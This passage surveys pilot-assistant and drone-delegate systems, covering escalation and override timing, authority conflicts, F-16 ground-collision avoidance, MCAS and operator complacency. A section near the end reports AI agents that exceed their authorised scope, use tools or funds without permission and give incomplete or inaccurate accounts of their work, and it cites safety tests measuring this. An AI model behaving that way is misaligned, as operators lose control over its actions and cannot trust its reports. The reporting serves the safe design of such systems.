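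Despite these mistakes, all eight pilots left all four of the system's display functions switched on during the full missions, although they could have turned any of them off. Three of the four met the developers' target of 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness. Miller suggests that the pilots tolerated the mistakes partly because the system was predictable and the buttons showed what it had inferred.

However, intent estimation ran only for "actions on contact", and the function for dividing tasks between the crew and the automation did not run at all. The trial therefore tested the associate's ability to rearrange displays much more than its ability to take over work. The results are also only the pilots' opinions, because the researchers had not yet analysed the performance data. The programme later tested the system in more than 90 flights.

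### Telling an error from a change of plan

A pilot who departs from the plan may have made a mistake or may have changed the plan on purpose. An associate should warn the pilot in the first case and help with the new plan in the second. Onken's group in Munich worked on this problem with two cockpit assistants. According to Onken's *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (1999), the earlier one, the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), flew successfully in a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA) applied the approach to military transport.

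*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA distinguished a pilot's errors from intentional actions. CAMA had one model of how a pilot should fly, based on handbooks and air traffic regulations, and another of how the individual pilot tended to fly. When the pilot's action fit neither model, CAMA compared it with the mission objectives and flight plan goals. If it classified the action as an error, it warned the pilot and proposed a correction. If it classified the action as intentional, it updated its own copy of the plan without interrupting the pilot.

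For example, a pilot who turns off the planned route to avoid a storm should not have to explain this to the computer. CAMA can infer the intention from the turn and plan the rest of the flight from the new course. But a pilot who is busy with the radio may drift off the route in much the same way. If CAMA classifies the drift as intentional, it will not warn the pilot when a warning is most needed, and it may even start planning from the mistaken course.

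Ten German Air Force transport pilots tried CAMA in a simulator in 1997 and 1998. Each flew three missions to a drop zone and back, with bad weather, other air traffic, missile sites and late changes of destination. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought CAMA would make flights safer and more efficient and improve their chances of survival. The pilots had just tried the system, and their opinions do not show how many errors it caught or how often it misread an intention. In March 2000, experienced military pilots also flew with CAMA in DLR's research aircraft.

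### From silence to taking over

CAMA's design was based on two requirements that Onken had set out for CASSY. First, an assistant must guide the crew's attention to the most urgent task. Second, if the crew knows about the task but has too much to do, the assistant must turn the situation into one that the crew can handle normally. Onken and Schulte later placed these requirements in a longer sequence, from doing nothing to taking over. Engineers call this progression escalation.

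| Step | When the associate uses it | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The operator is coping | The pilot is already entering a detour |
| Direct attention | The operator is busy with something less urgent | An alert draws the pilot's attention to the map |
| Simplify the task | The operator has too much to do | The associate prepares a detour that the pilot can accept with one button |
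| Take over | The operator cannot do the task, and failure would cost too much | The associate sends the drone the detour |

The Munich researchers give two reasons for making the computer wait before it sends a safe detour it has already found, although sending it at once would be quicker and might seem safer. The pilot is legally and morally responsible for the aircraft, and the researchers also assume that the pilot is the best source of knowledge and decisions in the system. The pilot may, for instance, have heard on the radio that the air-defence site is out of action. Instant correction could also make the pilot complacent. Whether an associate should ever be allowed to override the operator is a separate dispute.

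Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as "Clippy", is an example from outside aviation of why an associate needs restraint. It offered people help with their documents unasked. Miller and Dorneich describe it as the largest and most fully deployed associate up to 2006. They also call it infamous, although its goals and many of its methods resembled those of the military systems. A badly timed offer of help delays someone writing a letter by a few seconds, but it can do a pilot much more harm because it may come at a dangerous moment.

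Asking pilots in advance when they would like help does not solve the problem. Miller and Dorneich found that users' first ideas about how they wanted to interact with an associate often changed after even a short time with a working system. The escalation rules do not solve it either, because they set the order of the steps but not how long each should last.

### Counting back from the moment of damage

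In 2016, the Munich researchers published a method for timing the steps. They designed it for a drone pilot who has both a delegate and an associate. The method treats a wrong order and a missing order as the same problem, because in both cases the right command has to reach the delegate before any damage occurs. The associate repeats the following calculation throughout the mission:

1. Predict whether damage will occur if neither the pilot nor the associate does anything, and when.
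2. Find the command that would prevent it.
3. Estimate what the pilot is doing and has already noticed.
4. List the mental steps that the pilot still has to go through before giving the command, and estimate how long each will take, with some time to spare.
5. Place these steps on a timeline, working backwards from the moment of damage, so that the pilot gives the command only just in time.
6. Check when the first remaining step has to begin. If that time is still to come, do nothing. If it has passed, help the pilot with that step.

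The drone scenario illustrates this with invented numbers. A report of a new air-defence site arrives at 0 seconds, and the drone needs a new route by 90 seconds to stay out of range. The associate allows 10 seconds for the pilot to notice the report, 15 to understand that the route is now dangerous, 20 to choose a detour and 25 to enter it. These steps take 70 seconds in total, so a pilot who has not noticed the report has to start no later than 20 seconds after it arrives.

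| Remaining step | Time allowed | Latest start | What the associate does if the step is overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the report | 10 s | 20 s | Gives a general alert |
| Understand the danger | 15 s | 30 s | Highlights the site and the part of the route within its range |
| Choose a detour | 20 s | 45 s | Suggests a detour |
| Enter the detour | 25 s | 65 s | Sends the detour to the drone itself |

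In the first case, a pilot is studying an image and has not noticed the report. The associate stays silent for 20 seconds, because the pilot could still look up and deal with the problem alone, and then gives an alert. If the pilot looks at the map at 23 seconds, only three steps remain, and the first need not begin until 30 seconds, so the associate goes silent again. If the pilot sees the danger and enters a detour, the associate does nothing more. If the pilot glances at the map and returns to the image, the associate highlights the site at 30 seconds, suggests a detour at 45 and overrides the pilot at 65.

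Now suppose a pilot notices the report after 5 seconds and understands the danger by 20. The associate doesn't need to give an alert, because the pilot's next step is to choose a detour, which can wait until 45 seconds. If the pilot has chosen one by 40 seconds and starts to enter it, the associate does not step in. But if a radio call interrupts the pilot at 25 seconds and is still going on at 45, the associate suggests a detour. It skips the alert and the highlighting because they would only repeat what the pilot already knows.

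The two pilots face the same threat at the same distance, and the associate treats them differently only because it estimates that the first has noticed the site and the second has not. These estimates are difficult to make, and the method is only as good as they are. The alert at 20 seconds is pointless if the second pilot has already noticed the site, and the associate will leave too little time for the remaining steps if the first pilot has not.

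The time allowed for each step also affects when the associate steps in. The researchers call for buffers and worst-case assumptions, which protect the drone when the pilot is slow but make the associate step in earlier. A pilot who needs only 12 seconds to enter a route could start at 78 seconds and still finish in time, but an associate that allows 25 seconds would override that pilot at 65. Shorter buffers give the pilot more freedom but leave less time for the associate's help to work.

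### The method in a drone control station

The Munich researchers built such an associate into a ground control station. It monitored the pilot's inputs and simulated the pilot's thinking as the mission ran. It could show alerts and messages, highlight part of a screen, direct the pilot to another screen or override a command. Seventeen officers and cadets from the German armed forces tested it with a simulated reconnaissance drone. They had to photograph and classify targets while watching the map, looking for further targets and answering the radio. New threats and closed airspace appeared during the flights.

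After a training mission, each participant flew three missions, with the associate only in the second. The researchers compared the second mission with the average of the first and third. People usually improve with practice, so a before-and-after comparison would have attributed some of that improvement to the associate. Averaging the first and third missions removes most of this effect if people improve at a steady rate, but more of it remains if they improve mainly between the first and second missions.

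The main measure was a penalty score for entering closed airspace, exceeding resource limits such as fuel, and ignoring threats. This score was significantly lower with the associate. The researchers found no significant change in the participants' reconnaissance performance, workload or awareness of the situation. They had predicted no change in these and accepted that prediction. But a test with 17 people can easily miss a modest change, so the associate may still have affected all three.

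The associate had to deal with 31 situations. In 36% of them, a general alert and a highlighted change on the screen were enough for the pilot to find the rest of the solution. In 42%, the associate escalated to an override. The remaining 22% ended between these two levels of help. The researchers conclude that a fixed amount of help would usually have been wrong, since it would have told some pilots more than they needed and others too little.

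The share of overrides is high for a method meant to leave as much of the work as possible to the pilot. The difficulty of the missions may explain this. Trained people seldom make dangerous mistakes in ordinary flights, so the researchers overloaded the participants to give the associate something to correct. An overloaded pilot has little attention left for an alert. The share might be much lower in normal work, but the trial cannot show whether it would be, or how often the associate would interrupt a pilot who was coping well.

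The trial also did not compare gradual help with another way of intervening. An associate that overrode the pilot at the first sign of danger might have lowered the penalty score just as much. The argument for gradual help is that it keeps pilots attentive over weeks and months, while immediate correction would make them complacent. Three missions are too few to test this, and the researchers call for a long-term study.

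They also point out that an associate may do harm in a situation it was not designed for. They propose an associate that recognises the limits of its knowledge, tells the pilot when it has reached them and then stays silent. The drone associate could not yet do this.

### Adjusting help to the crew's workload

An operator may have enough time for a task and still be unable to do it, because other tasks need the same eyes or hands. The Munich institute's later associate for a military transport helicopter, described in a 2021 article, takes this into account. It supports both crew members. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the commander plans the mission and guides three reconnaissance drones, each with a delegate on board.

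The associate first works out what each crew member should be doing and is actually doing. It has a model of every task in the mission, from flying a take-off to switching off a light. It infers the crew's current tasks from where they look, what they press and what they say. If the crew does not do a planned task in time, the associate treats it as neglected.

The associate then estimates whether the crew can cope. The model gives each task eight numbers for how much it demands of different mental resources, such as seeing where things are, understanding speech or using the hands. Two tasks add more to the workload when they need the same resource than when they need different ones. Reading a map while flying low is harder than listening to a message while flying low, because the map and the terrain both need the pilot's eyes. The associate can predict a peak in workload by adding up the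 demands of the tasks planned for the next few minutes.

The associate considers stepping in when the crew neglects a task, when it predicts a peak in their workload, or when something sudden happens, such as a system failure. It checks whether the crew is already working on the problem. If not, it runs a simulation to see whether they could handle the problem along with their other tasks. If they could, it only directs their attention to the problem. Otherwise, it simplifies the situation, for instance by offering a button that carries out a solution or by having other software do more of the work. It may take over the task only if the crew cannot handle it and the risk is high or extreme.

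The drone associate of 2016 chose its help according to how much time was left. The helicopter associate bases its help on how much more the crew can take on, so the same mistake can lead to different kinds of help. In one flight, a pilot mistakenly switched on the landing lights over an area where enemies might see them. The pilot was flying low and could take on little more, so the associate pointed out the error and offered to correct it. The pilot accepted by pressing a button on the control stick.

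In another case, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off while enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy with the take-off and with finding the helicopter's position on the map, and had not completed the checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate predicted that the pilot could not also manage the checklist and, because the danger was serious, completed it itself. The pilot later rated the timing of this intervention 6 out of 7.

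Seven helicopter pilots, with an average of more than 3,900 flight hours, took part in the trials. They formed four crews, with one pilot serving in two of them. After about two days of training, the crews flew six missions, which lasted 46 minutes on average and included medical evacuations and the rescue of people from hostile areas. As in the drone trial, the researchers made the missions very stressful to provoke errors. They then went through 45 of the associate's interventions with the crews.

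| Crews' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |
| The associate gave too little support | 14% |

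The crews mostly approved of the interventions, but two figures point to problems with the design. In a third of the cases, they did not feel they had enough time to solve the problem, although the design's first rule is to let them work for as long as possible. They approved of the type of help in 93% of cases but clearly understood it in only 78%, so in at least 15% of cases they approved of help they did not clearly understand. A pilot may be right to accept such help, but will find it harder to notice when the associate has made a mistake.

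The researchers also report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. The crews flew no missions without it, so nobody knows how many of these errors they would have caught themselves. The case for the associate is strongest where the error was about to cause damage and the pilot had shown no sign of noticing it.

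Pilots found the associate's behaviour understandable but hard to predict, because its help depended on a calculation of their workload that they could not easily follow while they were busy. Occasionally, a pilot and the associate started the same task at once, and the pilot then had to spend time working out what had happened. The rotorcraft pilots of 1998 had found their associate almost always predictable, but it did little more than change their displays. The Munich researchers suggest that the associate should announce in advance which tasks it may take over. This would help the crew predict its actions, but would also give them another message to read at a busy time.

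### Digital co-pilots since 2025

Civil aviation has become more interested in associates because airlines and manufacturers are considering flights with fewer pilots in the cockpit. DLR (2025) describes a simulator study of an assistant called AIR-DA, which follows a pilot's radio conversations with air traffic control during taxi and take-off and helps with the resulting instructions and clearances. Later in the flight, it supports the pilot's decisions and landing preparations. Pilots went through three flight situations, once with AIR-DA and once without.

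The researchers used eye tracking to record what the pilots paid attention to, and also studied their decisions, workload, awareness of the situation and trust in the assistant. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, a report from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, says the results will show how much such an assistant can help when one person flies an airliner alone for part or all of a flight. That is a harder test than supporting a full crew, because no second pilot is there to notice if the assistant misses something or gives bad advice.

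DARWIN, another European project, has tested an assistant in flight. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports the first flights with people on board, in which the crew faced simulated emergencies. The assistant is meant to reduce the pilots' workload and make the automation easier to work with. The flights show that the system can run in a real aircraft, but finding out whether it reduces workload would require comparable flights without it.

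DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports early results for a narrower system, which 14 pilots used to choose another airport after a technical problem. The system considered criteria that pilots had named beforehand, such as distance and runway length. Eleven of the 14 said it helped them decide faster, and all considered it very useful. These are again the pilots' impressions. The system may also be closer to a tool than an associate, because the pilots turned to it once they knew they needed another airport, whereas an associate would have had to recognise that need itself.

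None of these trials isolates what a language model would add to an associate. One obvious use is to follow conversations, as AIR-DA has to do when air traffic control gives the pilot a new clearance. But misunderstandings are harder for an associate to deal with than for a delegate. A delegate can ask the pilot to repeat an unclear order, but an associate that asked about every unclear phrase on the radio would keep interrupting the pilot. Even if a language model understood every word, the associate would still have to estimate whether the pilot had understood them too, and how long it could wait before finding out.

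## Who decides when the operator and the agent disagree?

Suppose the drone pilot orders a route to the warehouse that passes within range of the new air-defence site. The delegate flies that route, while the associate may eventually replace it with another. Even if both agents have the same information about the site, they respond differently because their designers gave them different rights. The table lists these rights for the Munich researchers' design.

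| Right | Operator | Delegate | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | Yes | No | No |
| Break it into tasks | Yes | Only its own task, into subtasks | Yes |
| Question an order | Can reject any suggestion | No, but it may send a warning | Yes, but not the objective itself |
| Act unprompted | Yes | Only as its orders allow | Yes |
| Override | Yes | No | As a last resort, to prevent damage |
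| Switch the other off | Can switch off the associate, and can give the delegate new orders | No | No |

The researchers gave conflicting accounts of the first row in 2016. When they described their drone associate, they listed the authority to change the mission goal as one of the characteristics of a worker, and the associate is a worker. Their notation, published the same year, does not allow any agent that authority. Under the notation's rule, an associate that calculates that the fuel will not last for all six buildings can tell the pilot, but it cannot drop a building from the mission.

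The override row gives both the operator and the associate the power to countermand the other, so it does not settle who wins.

### The obedient delegate

In the Munich design, the delegate carries out a wrong order regardless of the danger, so that the pilot keeps full control of the aircraft. The associate is responsible for catching the pilot's mistakes.

Using separate software to fly the drone and to judge the pilot's orders has practical advantages. If the associate malfunctions, the pilot can switch it off and keep flying, which would be harder if one program did both jobs. Engineers can add an associate to an existing aircraft with few or no changes to the software on board, and run it on separate hardware. The researchers also expect the separation may make certification easier.

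The division works less well when the data link fails. The drone then continues with its old orders, and neither the pilot nor an associate in the ground station can send it a correction. If another air-defence site appears on the route, the drone's only protection is whatever instructions the pilot included beforehand.

Other designs let the subordinate do more than obey. At a minimum, it can warn the pilot, as Dudek and Schulte's reconnaissance agent does when its simulated drone runs into trouble. A warning takes some of the pilot's attention but leaves the decision to them. The subordinate can also hold an order until the pilot confirms it, as Ameri and colleagues' voice system does with critical commands. This takes time, and the designer must decide what happens if nobody answers. If the drone goes ahead after ten seconds of silence, the designer has in effect decided for an absent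 pilot.

Refusal transfers more authority to the machine, and how much depends on the grounds for refusing. Software needs only information about the aircraft to reject a target beyond its range, as the planner in Miller's Playbook had to. A delegate that refuses a feasible order because it is unwise would have to weigh a picture of the warehouse against the risk of losing the drone. That requires knowledge of the objective, which in the Munich notation belongs to a worker. A delegate that refuses on those grounds has taken over part of an associate's role, and it may be wrong. For example, a pilot who has heard on the radio that the site is out of action would have to contest the refusal while the lorries leave the warehouse.

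Language models introduce refusals that neither the operator nor the control system's designer chose. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This may well be sensible for a public service, but anyone who builds a delegate on such a model has to find out in advance which legitimate orders it will refuse.

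Strict obedience is therefore easiest to defend when an associate or a second person checks the orders. If the delegate is the only agent and the pilot works alone, nothing stops a wrong order, so the design should at least include a warning.

### The associate's override

The notation always gives the human final authority. Yet the same researchers let an associate override the human as a last resort, and their drone associate did so in 42% of the situations it dealt with. The two rules conflict whenever the associate replaces a command the pilot has given.

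One way to reconcile them is to say that the human's final authority covers the objective, while an override changes only a command that works against it. The pilot wants the pictures and wants the drone back, so an associate that sends the drone on a detour serves the pilot's own purpose. This argument is convincing when the pilot has made a slip, but much less so when the pilot has decided that the pictures are worth losing the drone, because the associate sees the same route into the site's range in both cases. The designers require commands to reflect the pilot's intent as closely as possible, but the associate has to infer that intent, and the disagreement may be about that inference.

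Another reply is that the pilot can authorise overrides before the mission, as pilots usually did with the early American associates. The associate then carries out the pilot's own decision, but that decision can go out of date. A pilot who authorises the associate to avoid every air-defence site may learn two hours later that one of them has been abandoned. If the pilot then routes the drone past it, an override would replace this decision with an earlier one made with less information. A later, explicit order should therefore normally cancel a general permission, provided the pilot knows about the danger.

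The off switch gives the pilot only limited control over overrides. The associate overrides a pilot who has run out of time or has not noticed the threat, and such a pilot is unlikely to switch it off in time. Switching it off afterwards prevents further overrides but also removes the protection against every other mistake. The pilot could instead leave it on and enter the original route again. But the Munich timing method treats a wrong order the same as a missing one, so it has no rule for yielding to a pilot who repeats a command. If the associate still predicted damage, it could override the pilot again.

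Whether the pilot has given no command or the wrong one matters a great deal for questions of authority. An associate that acts when the pilot has given no command contradicts nobody, but one that overrides a command is setting its own judgement against the pilot's. If the pilot repeats the command after a clear warning, it is much less likely to be a mistake.

Designers can also limit overrides to imminent damage, but they then have to decide what counts as damage. In the drone trial, damage meant crossing a threshold, which included entering closed airspace. A pilot might do that on purpose to get a drone home before its fuel runs out. The limit is easier to justify for outcomes that no operator would choose and that software can predict reliably. Designers should also make clear when an override ends. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project considered a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft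 for a disoriented or incapacitated pilot only until the pilot could take control again.

### Was the associate a subordinate all along?

If the pilot authorises everything in advance and can switch the associate off, the associate begins to look like a delegate with unusually broad orders. Miller similarly judged that the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had a largely hierarchical relationship with its pilots, even though it counts as a worker in the Munich notation.

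Miller's analysis of how the associate found places for the helicopter to hide shows why an agent's rank is hard to judge from its behaviour. He rates the autonomy of this function as very high because the pilots authorised it before take-off and could not interrupt the search once it began. But the task was narrow and gave the associate no power over the helicopter, and the pilots could ignore the results.

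An override can also be described as delegated work. An associate that sends the drone on a detour might be carrying out a standing order to keep it away from air defences. A delegate could follow an order that specific too, so little would then distinguish the two designs. The order "catch my mistakes" requires more than a delegate in the strict sense does. The agent needs to know the objective, monitor the pilot and hold back while the pilot is coping. It may also have to act on a danger that nobody listed before the flight.

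The remaining differences between the two designs are who starts the work and what the agent has to understand. The operator outranks the agent in both. The term "heterarchical" describes how an associate and a pilot share work when they agree, but it poorly describes what happens when they disagree. A designer who labels an agent an associate still has to specify which of the pilot's commands the agent may override, on what evidence and for how long.

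### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Fighter pilots already fly with software that can take the controls from them. In September 2014, the US Air Force began retrofitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The system uses a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If so, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system begins this pull at the last instant, at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the recovery.

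The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. It also states that three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is the laboratory's own estimate, but some individual rescues are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died if the software had needed their approval to act.

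Disoriented pilots are a harder case than unconscious ones because they can disagree with the system. They may feel that the aircraft is level and mistake the recovery for a malfunction. Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, when the retrofit had only just begun, one after becoming disoriented during an intercept and the other after losing his bearings on a landing approach. The system could in principle save such pilots, but a pilot who can cancel a mistaken recovery can also cancel a correct one. The override keeps final authority with the human but gives up some protection.

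The opposite risk is that the software recovers the aircraft when the pilot doesn't want it to. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and pulling up during an attack could ruin the attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the designers prioritized preventing nuisance warnings over recovering the aircraft. A safety system can't protect pilots who distrust it and switch it off. The designers used a related system, in which the pilot starts the recovery, to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance.

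The F-16's older system only warned the pilot to pull up. A former F-16 pilot writing for SOFREP recalls that its warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and that some were false alarms. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it must come while the danger is still less certain. An automatic recovery can wait until the danger is more certain. For this danger, taking over may therefore interrupt pilots less often than advising them. However, the laboratory's tally counts only the rescues, so it does not show how many recoveries pilots did not need.

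### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was a simple automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The original version used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and Boeing did not explain the function in the pilots' manual.

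On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading from the start, which caused the automatic system MCAS to push the nose down. The pilots could stop and reverse each movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds later because the reading was still high. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

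A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches in the cockpit, and landed safely. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used those switches, but this disabled the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser, and at high speed the pilots could not move it by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

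These accidents show the limits of the off switch. It saved one flight, but the pilots had to work out which function was counteracting their inputs, and the switch also disabled a control they needed. An associate's off switch should disable only the associate, as in the Munich design, where the pilot can still command the drone. The accidents also show the danger of software that activates again after every correction by the pilot. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show that the nose is too high. Its movement is also small enough for the pilots to counter by pulling on the control column.

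Ground-collision avoidance and MCAS are not cognitive agents, because they respond to physical measurements without information about the mission or an estimate of what the pilot has noticed. The F-16 record supports automatic overrides when the danger is easy to define and almost nobody would choose the outcome. It provides no evidence that software can distinguish a deliberate risk from an oversight. MCAS shows the danger of an override that depends on a single sensor. A cognitive agent might have detected that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed and that the crew kept pulling the nose up, but it might also have misread the crew's intentions, an error MCAS could not make because it did not infer them.

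### Delegates that go beyond their orders

Delegates have been predictable so far. The argument for having a delegate obey the pilot assumes that it does only what the pilot ordered. A planner that can only combine a fixed set of actions cannot act outside that set, though it can still choose badly within it. If the delegate is a language model that can choose its own tools, developers have to test whether it does only what the pilot ordered.

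In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of internal safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model, which the company had planned to release in October, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

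The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks without giving up early. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A drone pilot who orders a picture of the warehouse "by any available means" faces the same difficulty. The pilot wants the delegate to try another angle if cloud blocks the view, but not to cross closed airspace or borrow another team's drone. People leave such limits unspoken when they instruct a trained colleague, but a delegate that works hard to reach the goal will run into the limits that the order left out.

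Tests can be misleading about how well a model keeps to its limits. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in public use, and the first GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. The two tests set different tasks, so both results can be correct. A score of zero on one kind of task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another, and an operator in a control room will meet situations that neither test included.

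OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Restricting an agent's access does not depend on the agent's judgement, and the same approach suits a drone whose flight software accepts only certain commands. But such limits cannot enforce every order. The flight software may permit a route over a town because some missions need it, even though the pilot has told the delegate to avoid the town this time.

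A pilot who was not watching often has only the delegate's account of what it did, and that account may be inaccurate. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's own assessment, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. None of these models was flying an aircraft or running a power station, and their failure rates do not carry over to a delegate built for that work, but their inaccurate reports are still a warning for such designs. A pilot can correct a drone that leaves its assigned area if the map shows its real position, but may never learn that there is anything to correct if the only record is the delegate's own summary.

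## Who monitors whom, and how well does it work?

In a delegation design, the pilot monitors the drone, but the delegate has no information about whether the pilot is looking at the map, answering the radio or asleep. An associate monitors both the pilot and the drone, which gives the pilot a backup. The pilot still has to monitor the drone, and also has to judge whether the associate's alerts, suggestions and overrides are right.

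### Watching a delegate

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. One reason is that vigilance declines, so the longer someone waits for a rare signal, the more likely they are to miss it. A pilot who has seen the drone follow its route correctly for two hours may not notice its first wrong turn. Another reason is complacency. A complacent pilot can be alert but busy with work that seems more urgent than checking the drone. The out-of-the-loop problem appears when the pilot has to take over. The pilot may see the wrong turn at once but need time to find out why the drone took that route or how much fuel it has left.

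*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the founding experiment on this slow recovery. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. If they are right, telling a pilot to watch more carefully will not help much, because careful watching is still passive. Leaving the pilot some of the decisions would help more.

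In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. This is a problem for delegation, since people usually delegate because they have other work to do. Complacency is less of a character fault than the word suggests, because it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. But the pilot learns how reliable the drone is from routine flights, and the drone may be much less reliable in a situation that is new to both.

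Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which increases with the level of automation and as automation extends to later stages of a task. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness got worse, as did performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system selected actions as well as analysing information. Software that marks possible lorries in an image only analyses information, while a delegate that chooses its own route selects actions.

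Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. In a reply to David Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour that nobody can deduce from experiments. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from those studies. Their objection is a good reason not to use the meta-analysis to calculate how slowly a particular crew will recover, but a weaker reason to ignore the general pattern, which also appeared in the Munich fast-jet trials.

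Evidence from cars is less uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe some studies in which supervising partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload and others in which the workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

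All 18 experiments in the meta-analysis predate agents built on language models, so the effect may differ in size for people who supervise these agents. The problem could well be worse, because the agents sometimes misreport their own work. This is an inference that needs testing with people who supervise such agents for hours at a time.

### Watching several drones

The larger the span of control, the less often the operator can look at each vehicle. Suppose a pilot can spend a fifth of the time on monitoring, and a proper look at a drone takes four seconds. The pilot can check a single drone every 20 seconds, but can check each of five drones only every 100 seconds. The interval is the number of drones multiplied by the length of a look and divided by the share of time available. If one of the five drones needs a new route within 90 seconds, the pilot may not look at it in time.

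Real pilots do not check their drones in strict rotation, and they can check much less often when a delegate reports its own problems. But they then depend on those reports. If a delegate cannot detect a problem, the pilot will still take up to 100 seconds to notice it.

The pilot's own orders also need checking. In *Bewertung psychophysiologischer Mess-Sensoriken als Basis für nutzeradaptive Automation* (Mund, 2022), a German dissertation on measuring pilots' workload, eight German Air Force pilots each commanded a team of unmanned combat aircraft from a fighter simulator. Afterwards, they named unforeseen mission changes and unexpected drone behaviour as the main causes of high workload. The unexpected behaviour often occurred because pilots had forgotten to confirm a task they believed they had given.

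The missions were not a controlled comparison of team sizes, so they do not show how quickly such slips increase as a team grows. The number of aircraft may also be a poor measure of monitoring effort. In the trials by Heilemann and colleagues, for example, adding a swarm hardly changed that effort. A pilot may find it easier to monitor thirty aircraft that can be checked together at a glance than five that must be checked separately.

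### Estimating the operator's state

Changing the level of automation mid-flight may help operators who are bored or overloaded. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two ways of doing this. With adaptable automation, pilots change the setting themselves, which gives them another task when they may already have too many. With adaptive automation, software changes the setting. It can take over work from an overloaded pilot and hand work back to one who has too little to do. To do this, the software needs an estimate of the pilot's state, as an associate does.

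The helicopter associate inferred its crew's tasks from where they looked, their inputs and their speech. Similarly, the software in Mund's simulator compares what the pilot looks at and touches with a model of the pilot's possible tasks. Looking at an air-defence site might mean that the pilot is assessing the threat or planning an attack, so the software combines several clues before it infers a task. If the weapons are still off shortly before an attack, it can then warn the pilot only if the pilot isn't already setting them.

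The task model also scores each task's mental demands, as the helicopter associate's did. Drawing on expert interviews, Mund scored planning at only 2 out of 10 for visual-spatial demand and 3 for spatial thinking, because a fighter pilot in command usually knows where everyone is. Planning scored zero for listening only because the simulated drones did not use the radio, so the same task in a real cockpit would need different scores.

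Mund tested four sources of evidence about workload:

| Evidence | Participants and tasks | What it revealed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
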